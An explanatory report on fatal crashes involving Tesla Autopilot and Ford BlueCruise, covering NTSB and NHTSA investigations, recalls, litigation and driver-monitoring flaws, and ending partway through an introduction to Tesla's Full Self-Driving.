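Tesla's Autopilot has a longer public record of fatal crashes than any other partial automation system. The company released it in October 2015 and made it standard on new cars in 2019. NHTSA has reviewed nearly a thousand crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on. In 2025, a Florida jury held Tesla partly responsible for a death.

### How Autopilot worked

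A driver is using Autopilot when Tesla's adaptive cruise control (Traffic-Aware Cruise Control) and lane centring (Autosteer) are both on, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024).

Tesla designed Autosteer for controlled-access highways, which have ramps instead of junctions, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023). But drivers could also switch it on where other traffic crosses the road, as long as the car could detect the lane. For years Autopilot monitored drivers only by measuring torque on the steering wheel. In 2021 Tesla also began using the cabin camera in cars that had one.

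Autosteer resisted when a driver tried to adjust the steering, and turning the wheel harder switched it off but left cruise control on. Rival systems that NHTSA tested paused while the driver steered and then resumed automatically. NHTSA argued in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) that Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the steering.

### Williston, 2016

On the afternoon of May 7, 2016, a lorry turned left across a divided highway near Williston, Florida, in front of a 2015 Model S travelling at 74 mph. The car went under the trailer, which tore off its roof and killed the driver, Joshua Brown.

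NHTSA found that AEB neither warned the driver nor braked. Tesla had designed the system mainly to prevent rear-end collisions, and the side of a trailer, with open space beneath it, looks quite different from the back of a car. Tesla also suggested that the white trailer had been hard to see against a bright sky.

Autopilot had been on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. In that time, the car detected Brown's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, each time after an alert. The torque sensor may have missed a resting hand, but the pattern suggests that Brown did little driving beyond responding to the alerts. NHTSA estimated that the lorry had been visible for at least seven seconds before the crash. At 74 mph, a car covers about 230 metres in that time and needs roughly 60 metres to stop.

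The two federal agencies drew different conclusions. NHTSA examined whether AEB or Autopilot had failed to work as designed, and closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect. NTSB blamed the truck driver's failure to give way and Brown's overreliance on the automation, but added that Autopilot's design had "permitted his prolonged disengagement from the driving task".

In *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and to find better ways of sensing whether the driver is engaged. It also asked NHTSA to develop a way to check that carmakers had restricted the systems. In February 2020 NTSB's chairman said that the other five companies had replied but Tesla had not.

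### Mountain View, 2018

The second crash happened on a motorway, where Tesla did intend people to use Autopilot. On March 23, 2018, a 2017 Model X was heading south on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, towards an exit lane that splits off to the left. A paved triangle called a gore separates the exit lane from the highway and ends at a concrete barrier.

According to GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*, the car lost track of its lane lines and followed other lines to the left, into the gore. It then detected the markings on both sides of the gore and travelled almost midway between them, as though they marked a lane. It was no longer behind another vehicle, so the cruise control accelerated it towards the set speed of 75 mph. In the last three seconds the car went from 62 to about 71 mph, which gave it 30% more energy when it hit the damaged crash cushion in front of the barrier.

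The car gave no collision warning and did not brake. The driver, who died, did not brake or steer. The NTSB concluded that a game on his phone had probably distracted him. A lawyer for his family said the driver had complained that Autopilot had veered towards the same barrier on earlier trips. If so, knowing about the fault did not keep him watching for it.

NTSB made nine new recommendations and repeated seven old ones, ISHN reported. It asked NHTSA to find out whether Autopilot's limits and foreseeable misuse posed an unreasonable risk, and to work with SAE International on standards for driver monitoring. It also asked phone makers, including Apple, to lock distracting functions while someone is driving. Another recommendation was to expand the collision-avoidance tests in NHTSA's ratings programme to cover obstacles such as roadside barriers, which NHTSA (2020) addressed in its reply.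 Tesla improved the car's vision system after the crash and made the hands-off alerts come sooner.

### Delray Beach, 2019

On March 1, 2019, a crash much like the one in Williston happened in Delray Beach, Florida. A lorry pulled out across a highway, and a 2018 Model 3 drove under its trailer at about 68 mph. The crash killed the 50-year-old driver and tore off the car's roof, and the car coasted for another 1,680 feet (about 510 metres).

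The driver had switched on Autosteer only about ten seconds and some 300 metres before the impact, and the car did not detect his hands on the wheel for roughly the last eight seconds. Its cameras did not track the lorry consistently as it crossed. Once again the car gave no warning and did not brake, and the driver did nothing to avoid the trailer. Ten seconds is far too short for the slow loss of vigilance that psychologists describe, and he seems instead to have looked away because he had just switched the system on.

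NTSB again criticized a design that "permitted disengagement by the driver" and also faulted Tesla for not limiting the system to suitable conditions. It blamed NHTSA for not developing the checking method it had requested in 2017. NTSB was still pressing for the same safeguards in its *Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), which listed the recommendations awaiting action.

Tesla told the NTSB that such limits do not apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where they are suitable. SAE's standard supports Tesla on this narrow point, and Ford does not restrict its hands-on BlueCruise mode by road type. But drivers can judge whether a road is suitable only if they know what the system fails to detect, and probably neither Florida driver knew that Autopilot might not detect a lorry crossing ahead. General Motors had already shown with Super Cruise that a carmaker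 could use maps to restrict a system to certain roads.

### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

In August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation into eleven crashes between Teslas on Autopilot and roadside emergency vehicles such as police cars and fire engines. It upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA22002, in June 2022. By the end of August 2023 the agency had reviewed 956 crashes. Investigators studied video and vehicle data in detail for 446 of them and relied mainly on Tesla's own descriptions for the other 510, though they had video and data for some of those.

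| How NHTSA classified the crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The Tesla lost grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver apparently cancelled the steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot was not fully on, or was irrelevant | 81 | 7 |
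| The car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

NHTSA based its conclusions about Autopilot on the 467 crashes in the first three groups, about half the often-quoted figure of 956.

Investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in 109 of the frontal crashes. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 where it was visible for ten or more. At 70 mph a car covers about 155 metres in five seconds, nearly three times its stopping distance. Yet in 82% of the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

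Many of these drivers had met Tesla's monitoring requirements up to the moment of the crash. One of NHTSA's examples, a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, closely resembled the one in Williston. A 2023 Model Y on a rural highway with cross traffic hit the side of a lorry that was turning across its path.

The crashes with accidental steering overrides had a different cause, mode confusion. A driver who pulled on the wheel hard enough to switch Autosteer off might not notice, because the cruise control kept the car at the same speed. Of the 55 such crashes that investigators studied in detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the override.

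NHTSA concluded that Tesla was "an industry outlier" because it combined weak driver monitoring with a system that did much of the driving and was easy to switch on. This is a persuasive criticism of the design, but the analysis cannot show whether Autopilot made crashes more or less common. NHTSA examined cases selected because a crash had occurred, and people who crash while driving manually have often been looking away too.

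Tesla also did not know the true crash rate with Autopilot on. NHTSA found that the company mostly received automatic reports of crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and only 18% of police-reported crashes in the United States involve an airbag. Even so, these reports made Tesla's cars look worse than their rivals, because most other carmakers learn of crashes only when a customer makes a claim. NHTSA therefore put little weight on raw counts and looked at how each crash had happened.

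NHTSA's summary also overstates one result. According to the summary, an attentive driver would have had enough time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity in all 211 frontal crashes. Investigators had measured how long the hazard was visible for only about half of those crashes, and in eight of them it was visible for less than two seconds.

### The 2023 recall

On December 12, 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, every one it had built for the US market with Autosteer. The company stated that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". It also said that it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis and was acting to settle the case. Tesla sent the repair to the cars as a software update, so owners did not have to visit a dealer. By January 2026 the update had reached 98.8% of the cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

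The table summarises the five changes, which NHTSA listed in a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), along with their limits.

| Problem | Change | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers cancel the steering without noticing | An optional setting makes a steering override cancel the cruise control too, so the car slows noticeably | Off by default in cars already sold |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the motorway | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs | Drivers can still use it there |
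| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as it is on | Closer monitoring just after they switch it on | Tesla later altered the sensitivity |
| Drivers stop supervising | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera | Acts only after repeated failures |
| Drivers miss the alerts | Larger text, higher on the screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

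The update made misuse more inconvenient but did not meet the NTSB's 2017 request, because drivers could still use Autosteer on roads it was not designed for. The change near traffic lights would not have helped at Williston or Delray Beach, where the lorries crossed at places without traffic lights.

On April 25, 2024, the day NHTSA closed its main investigation, it opened another into whether the recall had worked, which it announced in *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). It already knew of 20 crashes in updated cars: nine frontal collisions, six losses of grip and five accidental overrides. When its engineers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. They also found that a driver could change the steering-override setting while driving. NHTSA wanted to know why Tesla had released other relevant fixes outside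 the recall, including one for cars that lose grip on wet roads.

It is hard to tell from twenty crashes among two million cars in four months whether the update reduced the risk. To find out, NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly distance driven on Autopilot with and without the new software. The agency has not published the results. Apparently it has not published a notice closing the case either, so the case seems to be still open more than two and a half years later.

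### The Key Largo crash and the Benavides verdict

Tesla settled most lawsuits over fatal Autopilot crashes before trial. The main exception concerns a crash near Key Largo, Florida, on April 25, 2019. George McGee was driving a 2019 Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked beyond the junction. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing by the Tahoe, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

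McGee was pressing the accelerator, which in a Tesla leaves Autosteer on but overrides the cruise control, so it will not brake. The car was going well above the 45 mph he had set. In its motion against the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was responsible because he was speeding, was not watching the road, and had overridden the part of the system that could have slowed the car.

The plaintiffs argued that McGee looked away because he trusted Autopilot, and that Tesla had encouraged this trust while letting the system run on a road it was not designed for. McGee testified that he had expected the car to warn him and brake if something was in the way.

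On August 1, 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, for a defective design and a failure to warn. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $43 million, and ordered the company to pay another $200 million as punishment. Tesla's two amounts add up to the $243 million reported in Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025), a law firm's account of the case.

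Tesla's strongest argument is that McGee was pressing the accelerator, because drivers have to be able to overrule the car. But this does not fully answer the plaintiffs' case. With Autosteer holding the lane, McGee could search the floor for longer than he could have in an ordinary car, which would probably have started to drift. A driver who presses the accelerator while Autosteer is on may not realise that the car is still steering but will no longer brake. In the accidental overrides NHTSA found, by contrast, the car kept its speed but no longer steered.

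A similar question may arise in Texas, where a Model 3 crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

The trial judge refused to set the Benavides verdict aside in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. On July 9, several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for business interests, argues that it makes no sense to punish Tesla when the jury held the driver mainly responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects to a rule that would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in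 the industry. That argument is awkward for Tesla because NHTSA complained that the company's safeguards were weaker than its rivals'.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or at least cap the punitive award at three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court based the cap on Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive award would fall from $200 million to about $128 million. A cap based on the full $129 million in compensation would not reduce the award, because three times that amount is more than the jury awarded. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, and the court does not appear to have ruled since.

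### The dispute over the names

NHTSA objected to the name as well as the design. It argued that "Autopilot" suggests a driver who is not in control, whereas most carmakers use words such as "assist" or "team". Some evidence supports this. In a 2019 IIHS survey, 48% of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using a system called Autopilot, compared with a third or fewer for each of four rival names. But most of those people had never used the system, and their opinion of a name does not show how they would drive.

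California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, took Tesla to an administrative court over the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. Tesla's advertising described Full Self-Driving as designed for trips that required no action by the person in the driver's seat. The DMV said the cars could not drive themselves when the advertising ran and still cannot, according to Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms*.

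The judge agreed with the DMV, and in December 2025 the department adopted the ruling that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and broke state law, as it announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). Tesla had 60 days to correct its marketing or face a 30-day suspension of sales. It had already changed the second name to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), and it now stopped using "Autopilot" to market cars in California. On February 17, 2026, the DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that it would not suspend sales. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla had argued that the department had known about the names for years without objecting. If so, that is a fair criticism of the DMV, but the names were still misleading.

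The names have also caused Tesla legal trouble in other courts. In February 2023 a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine that was blocking a Californian motorway after an earlier crash. The driver died and his brother was badly hurt. A federal judge let the family argue that Tesla had misrepresented the system, and described the name "Autopilot" as misleading, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a Chinese news report. Tesla settled in September 2026 on confidential terms. It is still fighting a class action by buyers who say its "self-driving" claims deceived them. Tesla argues that nobody has shown that every buyer saw the statement in question, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*.

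In January 2026 Tesla stopped including Autosteer with new cars in the United States and Canada. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control is still standard, but buyers who want the car to steer must subscribe to Full Self-Driving (Supervised). That system also works on city streets and, despite its name, is Level 2. Cars sold earlier with Autopilot keep it, so the roughly two million in the recall still depend on the 2023 update.

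## Ford BlueCruise: two crashes into stopped cars

Ford's BlueCruise has two safeguards that Autopilot lacked at Williston. A camera checks where the driver is looking, and the hands-free mode works only on mapped motorways. Even so, in early 2024 two 2022 Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode ran into stopped cars eight days apart, killing three people. The NTSB investigated the crashes together and found that neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact.

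| | San Antonio, Texas | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | February 24, 2024, 9:48 pm | March 3, 2024, 3:16 am |
| Road | Interstate 10, centre lane | Interstate 95, left lane, in a work zone |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph |
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Deaths | The driver of the stopped car | The drivers of two stopped cars |
| The Ford's driver | Looking mostly at the centre screen | Impaired by alcohol, and probably looking at a phone |

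### San Antonio

The Ford's 44-year-old driver was on his way home to Houston and following directions to a charging station. A 1999 Honda CR-V was stopped in the lane ahead. The NTSB could not find out why it had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol level was about four times the Texas limit.

The road was straight and lit, traffic was light, and at least some of the Honda's lights were probably on. An approaching driver could see the Honda from 1,300 feet (about 400 metres), or 12 seconds away at the Ford's speed. A woman driving some way ahead of the Ford came upon the Honda suddenly but changed lanes in time.

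The Ford's monitoring camera recorded where its driver looked in the last five seconds. The distances in the table follow from the car's speed.

| Seconds before impact | Where the driver looked | Distance to the Honda at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Centre screen | 167 m |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 120 m |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Centre screen | 107 m |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 53 m |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Centre screen | 40 m |
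| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 7 m |

The glance at 120 metres was his last chance to stop. If he had responded in 1.5 seconds, he would have had 70 metres left and needed about 64 to stop with perfect braking. But the glance lasted 0.4 seconds, and it is hard to tell in that time that a car is stationary. The main clue at night is that the car's image grows, and the Honda's apparent width grew by only about a tenth of a degree during the glance.

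He also had little reason to expect a stopped car on a quiet motorway. NTSB cites an experiment by Kosovicheva and colleagues in which people saw driving scenes very briefly. When only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, people missed 57% of the hazards, even though they were obvious. The driver told police he "saw a black thing, and that's about all."

### Philadelphia

A Toyota Prius had apparently broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Prius's driver was standing beside the Elantra and the Elantra's driver was getting out when the Ford hit the Elantra.

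The Ford's driver, a 23-year-old woman, had switched on hands-free mode 86 seconds before the crash, at 78 mph. The car passed the first 45 mph sign about 50 seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice Pennsylvania's limit, and a blood test also found cannabis. Two seconds before impact, the monitoring camera recorded her facing forward with her forearms on the wheel, holding a dark object that looks like a phone. She told police that the car had been in "auto drive" and going no faster than 64 mph.

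A Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford may have hidden the Elantra from the Ford's driver. The Genesis swerved round the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers. NTSB could not tell when it had left the lane, because the Ford stored only two seconds of the relevant data. But two seconds before the impact, the Genesis was in the next lane, about 7 metres beyond the back of the Elantra. The Ford's driver had a clear view for at least those two seconds, starting from 64 metres away. Without the Genesis, she would have had a clear view for about five seconds.

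The NTSB concluded that she had "adequate opportunity" to notice the stopped cars and take evasive action. That is doubtful if the Genesis left the lane at the last moment. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to respond would by then have been 16 metres from the Elantra, still doing 71 mph. At the 45 mph limit, the same driver could have seen the Elantra from the same distance and stopped about 10 metres short of it. Her speed may therefore have mattered as much as the alcohol or the phone.

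### Why the cruise control did not slow down

Both Fords were going faster than 65 mph. Above that speed, their cruise control does not respond to stationary vehicles, so it would not have slowed for the Honda or the Elantra even if the sensors had detected them clearly.

Ford told the NTSB that other carmakers weigh the risk of false braking in the same way, and the complaints about phantom braking in Teslas show that the concern is real.

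However, the rule may have made the San Antonio crash much worse. If the cruise control had started braking at a moderate 3.5 metres per second squared when the Honda was 100 metres away, the Ford would have hit it at about 46 mph instead of 75. The braking might also have made the driver look up.

In Philadelphia the rule probably made no difference, because the car's data show no stationary vehicle until the car was 15 metres from it. But the data cover only the vehicle that the software had identified as the one ahead, so they would not show a radar echo that the software had already discarded.

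Ignoring stopped vehicles is easier to defend in ordinary cruise control, where the driver still steers, than in a hands-free system that runs at up to 80 mph. Ford could have removed the mismatch by limiting hands-free driving to 65 mph, but that would have made the system less attractive on roads where most traffic goes faster.

### Why emergency braking did not act

AEB was switched on in both cars. In San Antonio the module that should have stored the sensor data recorded nothing about the crash, so nobody knows whether the car detected the Honda. The Philadelphia car recorded this:

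| Seconds before impact | Vehicle ahead, from camera and radar combined | Confidence (0 to 5) | Collision warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 | Moving, 71 m ahead and about 5 m to the right | 0 | None |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | None | 0 | None |
| 0.4 | Stationary, 15 m ahead | 0 | None |
| 0.2 | Stationary, 8 m ahead | 0 | None |
| 0 | Contact | 0 | Requested in the last 0.2 seconds |

The moving vehicle was almost certainly the Genesis. Over the next second, the record shows nothing ahead, while the distance to the Elantra fell from about 50 metres to 20. The forward camera never registered a threat, so NTSB thinks the late detection came from the radar. But a small still image from that camera, taken one second before impact, shows the Elantra about 30 metres away, with what looks like a person beside it.

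Automatic braking required a confidence of 5, and the system's confidence never rose above 0. A lower threshold would hardly have helped, because even if the car had braked fully as soon as it detected the Elantra, with the usual 0.2-second delay, it would have hit the Elantra only about 5 mph more slowly. The late detection was the more serious failure. The system also requested the warning too late to help, when the car was at most 6 or 7 metres from the Elantra. The data do not show whether the warning ever sounded.

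Ford told NTSB that it would not expect current systems combining radar and cameras to brake for a stationary car at high speed at night. Buyers had no easy way of knowing this. The owner's manual states that AEB responds to vehicles at any speed up to the car's maximum, although it warns of poorer detection at night. The Mach-E did well in crash-avoidance tests by NHTSA, IIHS and Euro NCAP, but the two American programmes tested AEB against a stopped car at no more than 25 mph, and Euro NCAP at no more than 50 mph.

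### How the driver monitor missed the distraction

In hands-free mode, BlueCruise relies on a camera on the steering column to check the driver's attention. The software sorts the driver's gaze into zones such as the windscreen, the instruments and the centre screen, and counts the driver as attentive only when they are looking at the windscreen. If the driver looks elsewhere for five continuous seconds, the car shows a message and sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instruments, where the message appears, the chime sounds three seconds later. If the driver still doesn't look up, the alerts become more insistent, and finally the car brakes, either to about 6 mph or to a stop.

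A 0.2-second glance at the windscreen normally restarts the five-second timer. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds out of every 5 and never get an alert. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the road for a total of one second, and the system classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

The system had alerted the driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. By the second alert, the Honda was in view about 270 metres ahead. He must have looked up, because the alert ended, but within about three seconds he was looking at the screen again. The alert came early enough to prevent the crash, but he could end it with a glance too brief for him to notice the Honda.

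NTSB compares this design with Euro NCAP's monitoring requirements, which call for a warning when the driver looks away for three seconds or when shorter glances away add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period. The count restarts only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds.

These stricter rules might not have prevented the crash. The data prove only that the driver looked away for about 10 of the last 30 seconds. NTSB's calculation of 14 to 20 seconds is mistaken, because the glance that triggered the alert at 29 seconds must have begun at least 34 seconds before the crash, so most of it falls outside the period. If he had looked at the road for two seconds between the alerts, the count would have restarted and might have reached 10 only just before impact, or not at all. The three-second limit would have triggered the second alert at least two seconds sooner.

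In the Philadelphia crash, the monitor classified the driver with high confidence as looking at the road for all of the last five seconds. To find out why, NTSB investigators sat a man in the same position in another 2022 Mach-E and had him hold a phone at the top of the steering wheel. The monitor classified him as looking through the windscreen when he looked at the phone, whether he held it upright or sideways. When he looked at the top of the wheel without a phone there, it correctly classified his gaze as off the road.

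The camera estimates the direction of the driver's gaze but not its distance, and the phone was in the same direction as the road beyond it. Eyes turn inwards to look at something close, but only by about 3 degrees each for a phone 60 centimetres away, and this camera's error can be as large as 4.1 degrees. Detecting the phone itself, or hands in a position that suggests one, would be more practical, but that isn't easy with this camera because almost all of the phone was outside the picture. Euro NCAP's tests include phone use, but the highest phone position that NTSB describes in them is just below the view through the windscreen. A car could perhaps pass the tests and still miss a phone held a little higher.

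The monitor was not designed to detect drunkenness or drowsiness. Ford's separate drowsiness warning depends on the driver's steering, so it cannot work while the car is steering itself.

### Optional safeguards

The Mach-E has a form of speed assistance that Ford calls Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control. It adjusts the cruising speed to the limit shown on signs or in the car's map, plus a tolerance of up to 20 mph that the driver chooses. BlueCruise works with or without it.

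NTSB infers that speed assistance was off in Philadelphia, because with the temporary 45 mph limit it would have allowed no more than 65 mph. The inference is probably right, but it assumes the camera had read the temporary signs. The map still gave the normal limit of 55 mph, and with that limit speed assistance would have allowed 75 mph. The car recorded neither the limit it had detected nor whether speed assistance was on.

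At 65 mph, the Ford would have had only about a fifth less kinetic energy than at 72 mph. Some tolerance is reasonable because these systems misread speed limits, as Thatcham's tests showed. But a 20 mph tolerance in a 45 mph work zone removes most of the benefit.

The work zone did not restrict BlueCruise. Lane closures or much narrower lanes usually make the hands-free mode unavailable, but these lanes were 11 feet wide instead of 12, which was within the system's limits. BlueCruise also did not shorten the time before an alert, although the road was more demanding than usual.

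Drivers can also use BlueCruise with AEB turned off, which is one reason IIHS rated its safeguards poor. This did not contribute to either crash, because both drivers had left AEB on. It is still a bad combination, since a driver who is not holding the wheel is likely to need automatic braking more than one who is.

### The missing crash data

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on a forum for Mach-E owners. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when NTSB investigators contacted the company.

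The cars could send data to Ford, but the company had set up its programmes to study how BlueCruise performed, not to detect crashes. One collected continuous data on mapped motorways, but its record of the San Antonio trip ends five and a half minutes before the crash, and it captured none of the Philadelphia trip. Another recorded the monitor's alerts, so investigators know when they occurred. Ford could not learn from either programme whether the airbags had gone off.

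The Mach-E can also call emergency services after a crash, but the owner must turn this feature on and pair a phone. In Philadelphia, the car started a call two seconds after the crash and took about seven minutes to complete it. The NTSB could not confirm that the city's emergency services received the call. The data sent to Ford did not show whether BlueCruise was on.

These gaps weaken NHTSA's oversight. Since 2021 the agency has required carmakers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within the previous 30 seconds, but carmakers can report only the crashes they know about. By the end of 2025 Ford had reported 35 incidents and Tesla had reported 2,439, about 85% of the total for all carmakers. Tesla learned of 83% of its incidents from data sent by the cars. The difference between the two companies' totals is therefore weak evidence of which system is safer, and there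 have probably been more BlueCruise crashes than Ford has reported.

Investigators also depend on the carmaker to read the car's stored data. Without Ford's help, the NTSB and the police could not have established that BlueCruise was on in either crash. Ford suggested that a loss of power might explain the missing San Antonio data, but the car's hazard lights were flashing when police arrived, so it still had some power.

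The European Union requires new cars to record the state of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. In 2024 NHTSA extended the required recording period in the United States from 5 seconds to 20, but the rule still does not require data on automation. The agency had planned to consider requiring such data but dropped the plan in 2025.

### Probable causes and recommendations

NTSB attributed the San Antonio crash to the driver's distraction, probably by the navigation display, and considered the distraction a result of overreliance on the automation. It listed two contributing factors: the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position in the lane, which may have resulted from its driver being drunk.

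The NTSB blamed the Philadelphia crash on alcohol impairment, possibly made worse by cannabis, and on distraction, probably by a phone. As in the other crash, it also blamed the driver's overreliance on BlueCruise. The contributing factors were the driver's speed, about 27 mph over the limit, and Ford's failure to integrate speed assistance properly with BlueCruise.

The evidence for overreliance is weaker than the evidence for distraction. Drivers of cars without automation also look at navigation screens and phones, and drive drunk. The San Antonio driver's behaviour does suggest overreliance, because it would be hard to steer by hand at 75 mph while looking away for four seconds out of five. In Philadelphia, investigators never interviewed the driver and did not know how well she understood BlueCruise. NTSB took the phone's position as a sign that she was trying to avoid alerts, but people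 also hold a phone high to see the road behind it.

In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, delivered at the public meeting, NTSB chair Homendy said that she often uses adaptive cruise control in her own Subaru but avoids its lane centring because "I will get distracted".

In letters dated April 14, 2026, NTSB (2026) sent its recommendations to Ford and the federal government and asked for replies within 90 days. It asked Ford to make two changes in new vehicles:

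- The driver monitor should warn about repeated short glances away from the road, distinguish the road from an object held in front of it, and give its alerts soon enough to keep such glances short.
- BlueCruise should work only with AEB on, and speed assistance should use tolerances that suit the road and the system's abilities.

NTSB asked NHTSA to require similar monitoring in every new car with partial automation. It also wanted these cars to record what the automation was doing and notify the manufacturer after a serious crash. NTSB repeated an earlier request for technology that prevents or limits driving by people impaired by alcohol. Congress had ordered a rule on this by November 2024, but NHTSA missed the deadline.

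The Department of Transportation, which oversees NHTSA, received a broader request for guidelines on partial automation, including maximum speeds based on what a system can do.

Ford pointed out that alcohol had impaired one of the two drivers and promised to give the recommendations "serious consideration", Shepardson reported. Alcohol does not explain the San Antonio crash, where police found no sign that the Ford's driver was intoxicated. Homendy said both crashes would still have happened with the updated version of BlueCruise.

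### Would FMVSS 127 have changed the outcome?

The US emergency braking standard will not apply to cars already on the road. NTSB concluded that the standard covers the circumstances of these crashes, but that is only partly true.

At 72 or 75 mph, a car that meets the standard must brake before hitting a stopped vehicle, but the rule does not specify how early or how hard. If it braked as early as a car at 62 mph needs to, it would hit the vehicle at about 40 mph, a crash the Honda's driver would probably have survived. However, the standard does not guarantee that. In the 62 mph tests, the driver is already braking, and neither of these drivers braked.

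NTSB also states that the requirements for stopped vehicles apply at night. But NHTSA runs all its track tests with a target car in daylight, and only its pedestrian tests include darkness. A carmaker could therefore pass with a system that at night detects a stopped car too late, as the Philadelphia car did.

Slower impacts would also have helped the two men in Philadelphia less. The low risk of serious injury that NTSB cites at 39 mph applies to rear-end collisions between vehicles, but one of the men was on foot and the other was climbing out of his car. Their best chance was for the Ford to stop completely. The standard would require a car to do that in a daytime test at the 45 mph limit, so the standard would have helped most if something had also kept the Ford's speed down.

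### NHTSA's investigation

NHTSA opened its own investigation of BlueCruise on April 25, 2024, the same day it began checking Tesla's Autopilot recall. In January 2025, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. The analysis covers 129,222 vehicles from model years 2021 to 2024, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates probe into Ford's BlueCruise following fatal crashes*.

The agency's early findings resemble NTSB's. IoT World Today's *NHTSA Expands Investigation Into Ford's BlueCruise Hands-Free Tech* quotes it as identifying "limitations in the detection of stationary vehicles in certain conditions". These include poor lighting and possible false detections at long range above 62 mph.

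NHTSA's June 2025 letter to Ford, *Information Request ID EA25001-01*, mentions four known frontal collisions involving Mach-Es with BlueCruise, including the two fatal ones. That is too few to estimate a crash rate, and there may have been others because Ford has difficulty learning of crashes.

In March 2026, NHTSA said it had three BlueCruise investigations pending and would review NTSB's recommendations, Shepardson reported. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result since. The outcome matters to current owners because NTSB asked Ford to change only its new vehicles, while a recall would also cover cars already on the road.

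## Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on city streets

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, drives on ordinary streets as well as motorways, whereas Ford limits hands-free BlueCruise to mapped motorways. The driver enters a destination and the car follows the route, choosing lanes, stopping at traffic lights and stop signs, making turns and giving way to other traffic.

FSD is still Level 2, because the driver must watch the road at all times and correct the system's mistakes. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) notes that Tesla classifies FSD as Level 2 and that the driver remains responsible for obeying traffic laws.

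Supervising Full Self-Driving on city streets is harder than supervising a motorway system, which mainly has to follow a lane and avoid the vehicle ahead. In a left turn across oncoming traffic, for example, both the system and the driver must check that the gap is large enough. If the turn takes five seconds and oncoming cars travel at 45 mph, the nearest one must be more than 100 metres away. The system and the driver must also allow for a car hidden behind a waiting lorry, and for people on the crossing at the end of the turn.

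### From camera images to a path

Early versions of FSD relied heavily on rules that engineers had written by hand. In 2024 Tesla replaced most of that code for city driving with a neural network trained on video of people driving. Tesla has not published the full design, but learned driving models generally work like this:

1. Cameras around the car supply images many times a second, and the network converts them into numbers that describe lane edges, vehicles, signals and so on.
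2. It combines the views from all the cameras with those from the last few seconds, so that it can keep track of a pedestrian who has walked behind a van.
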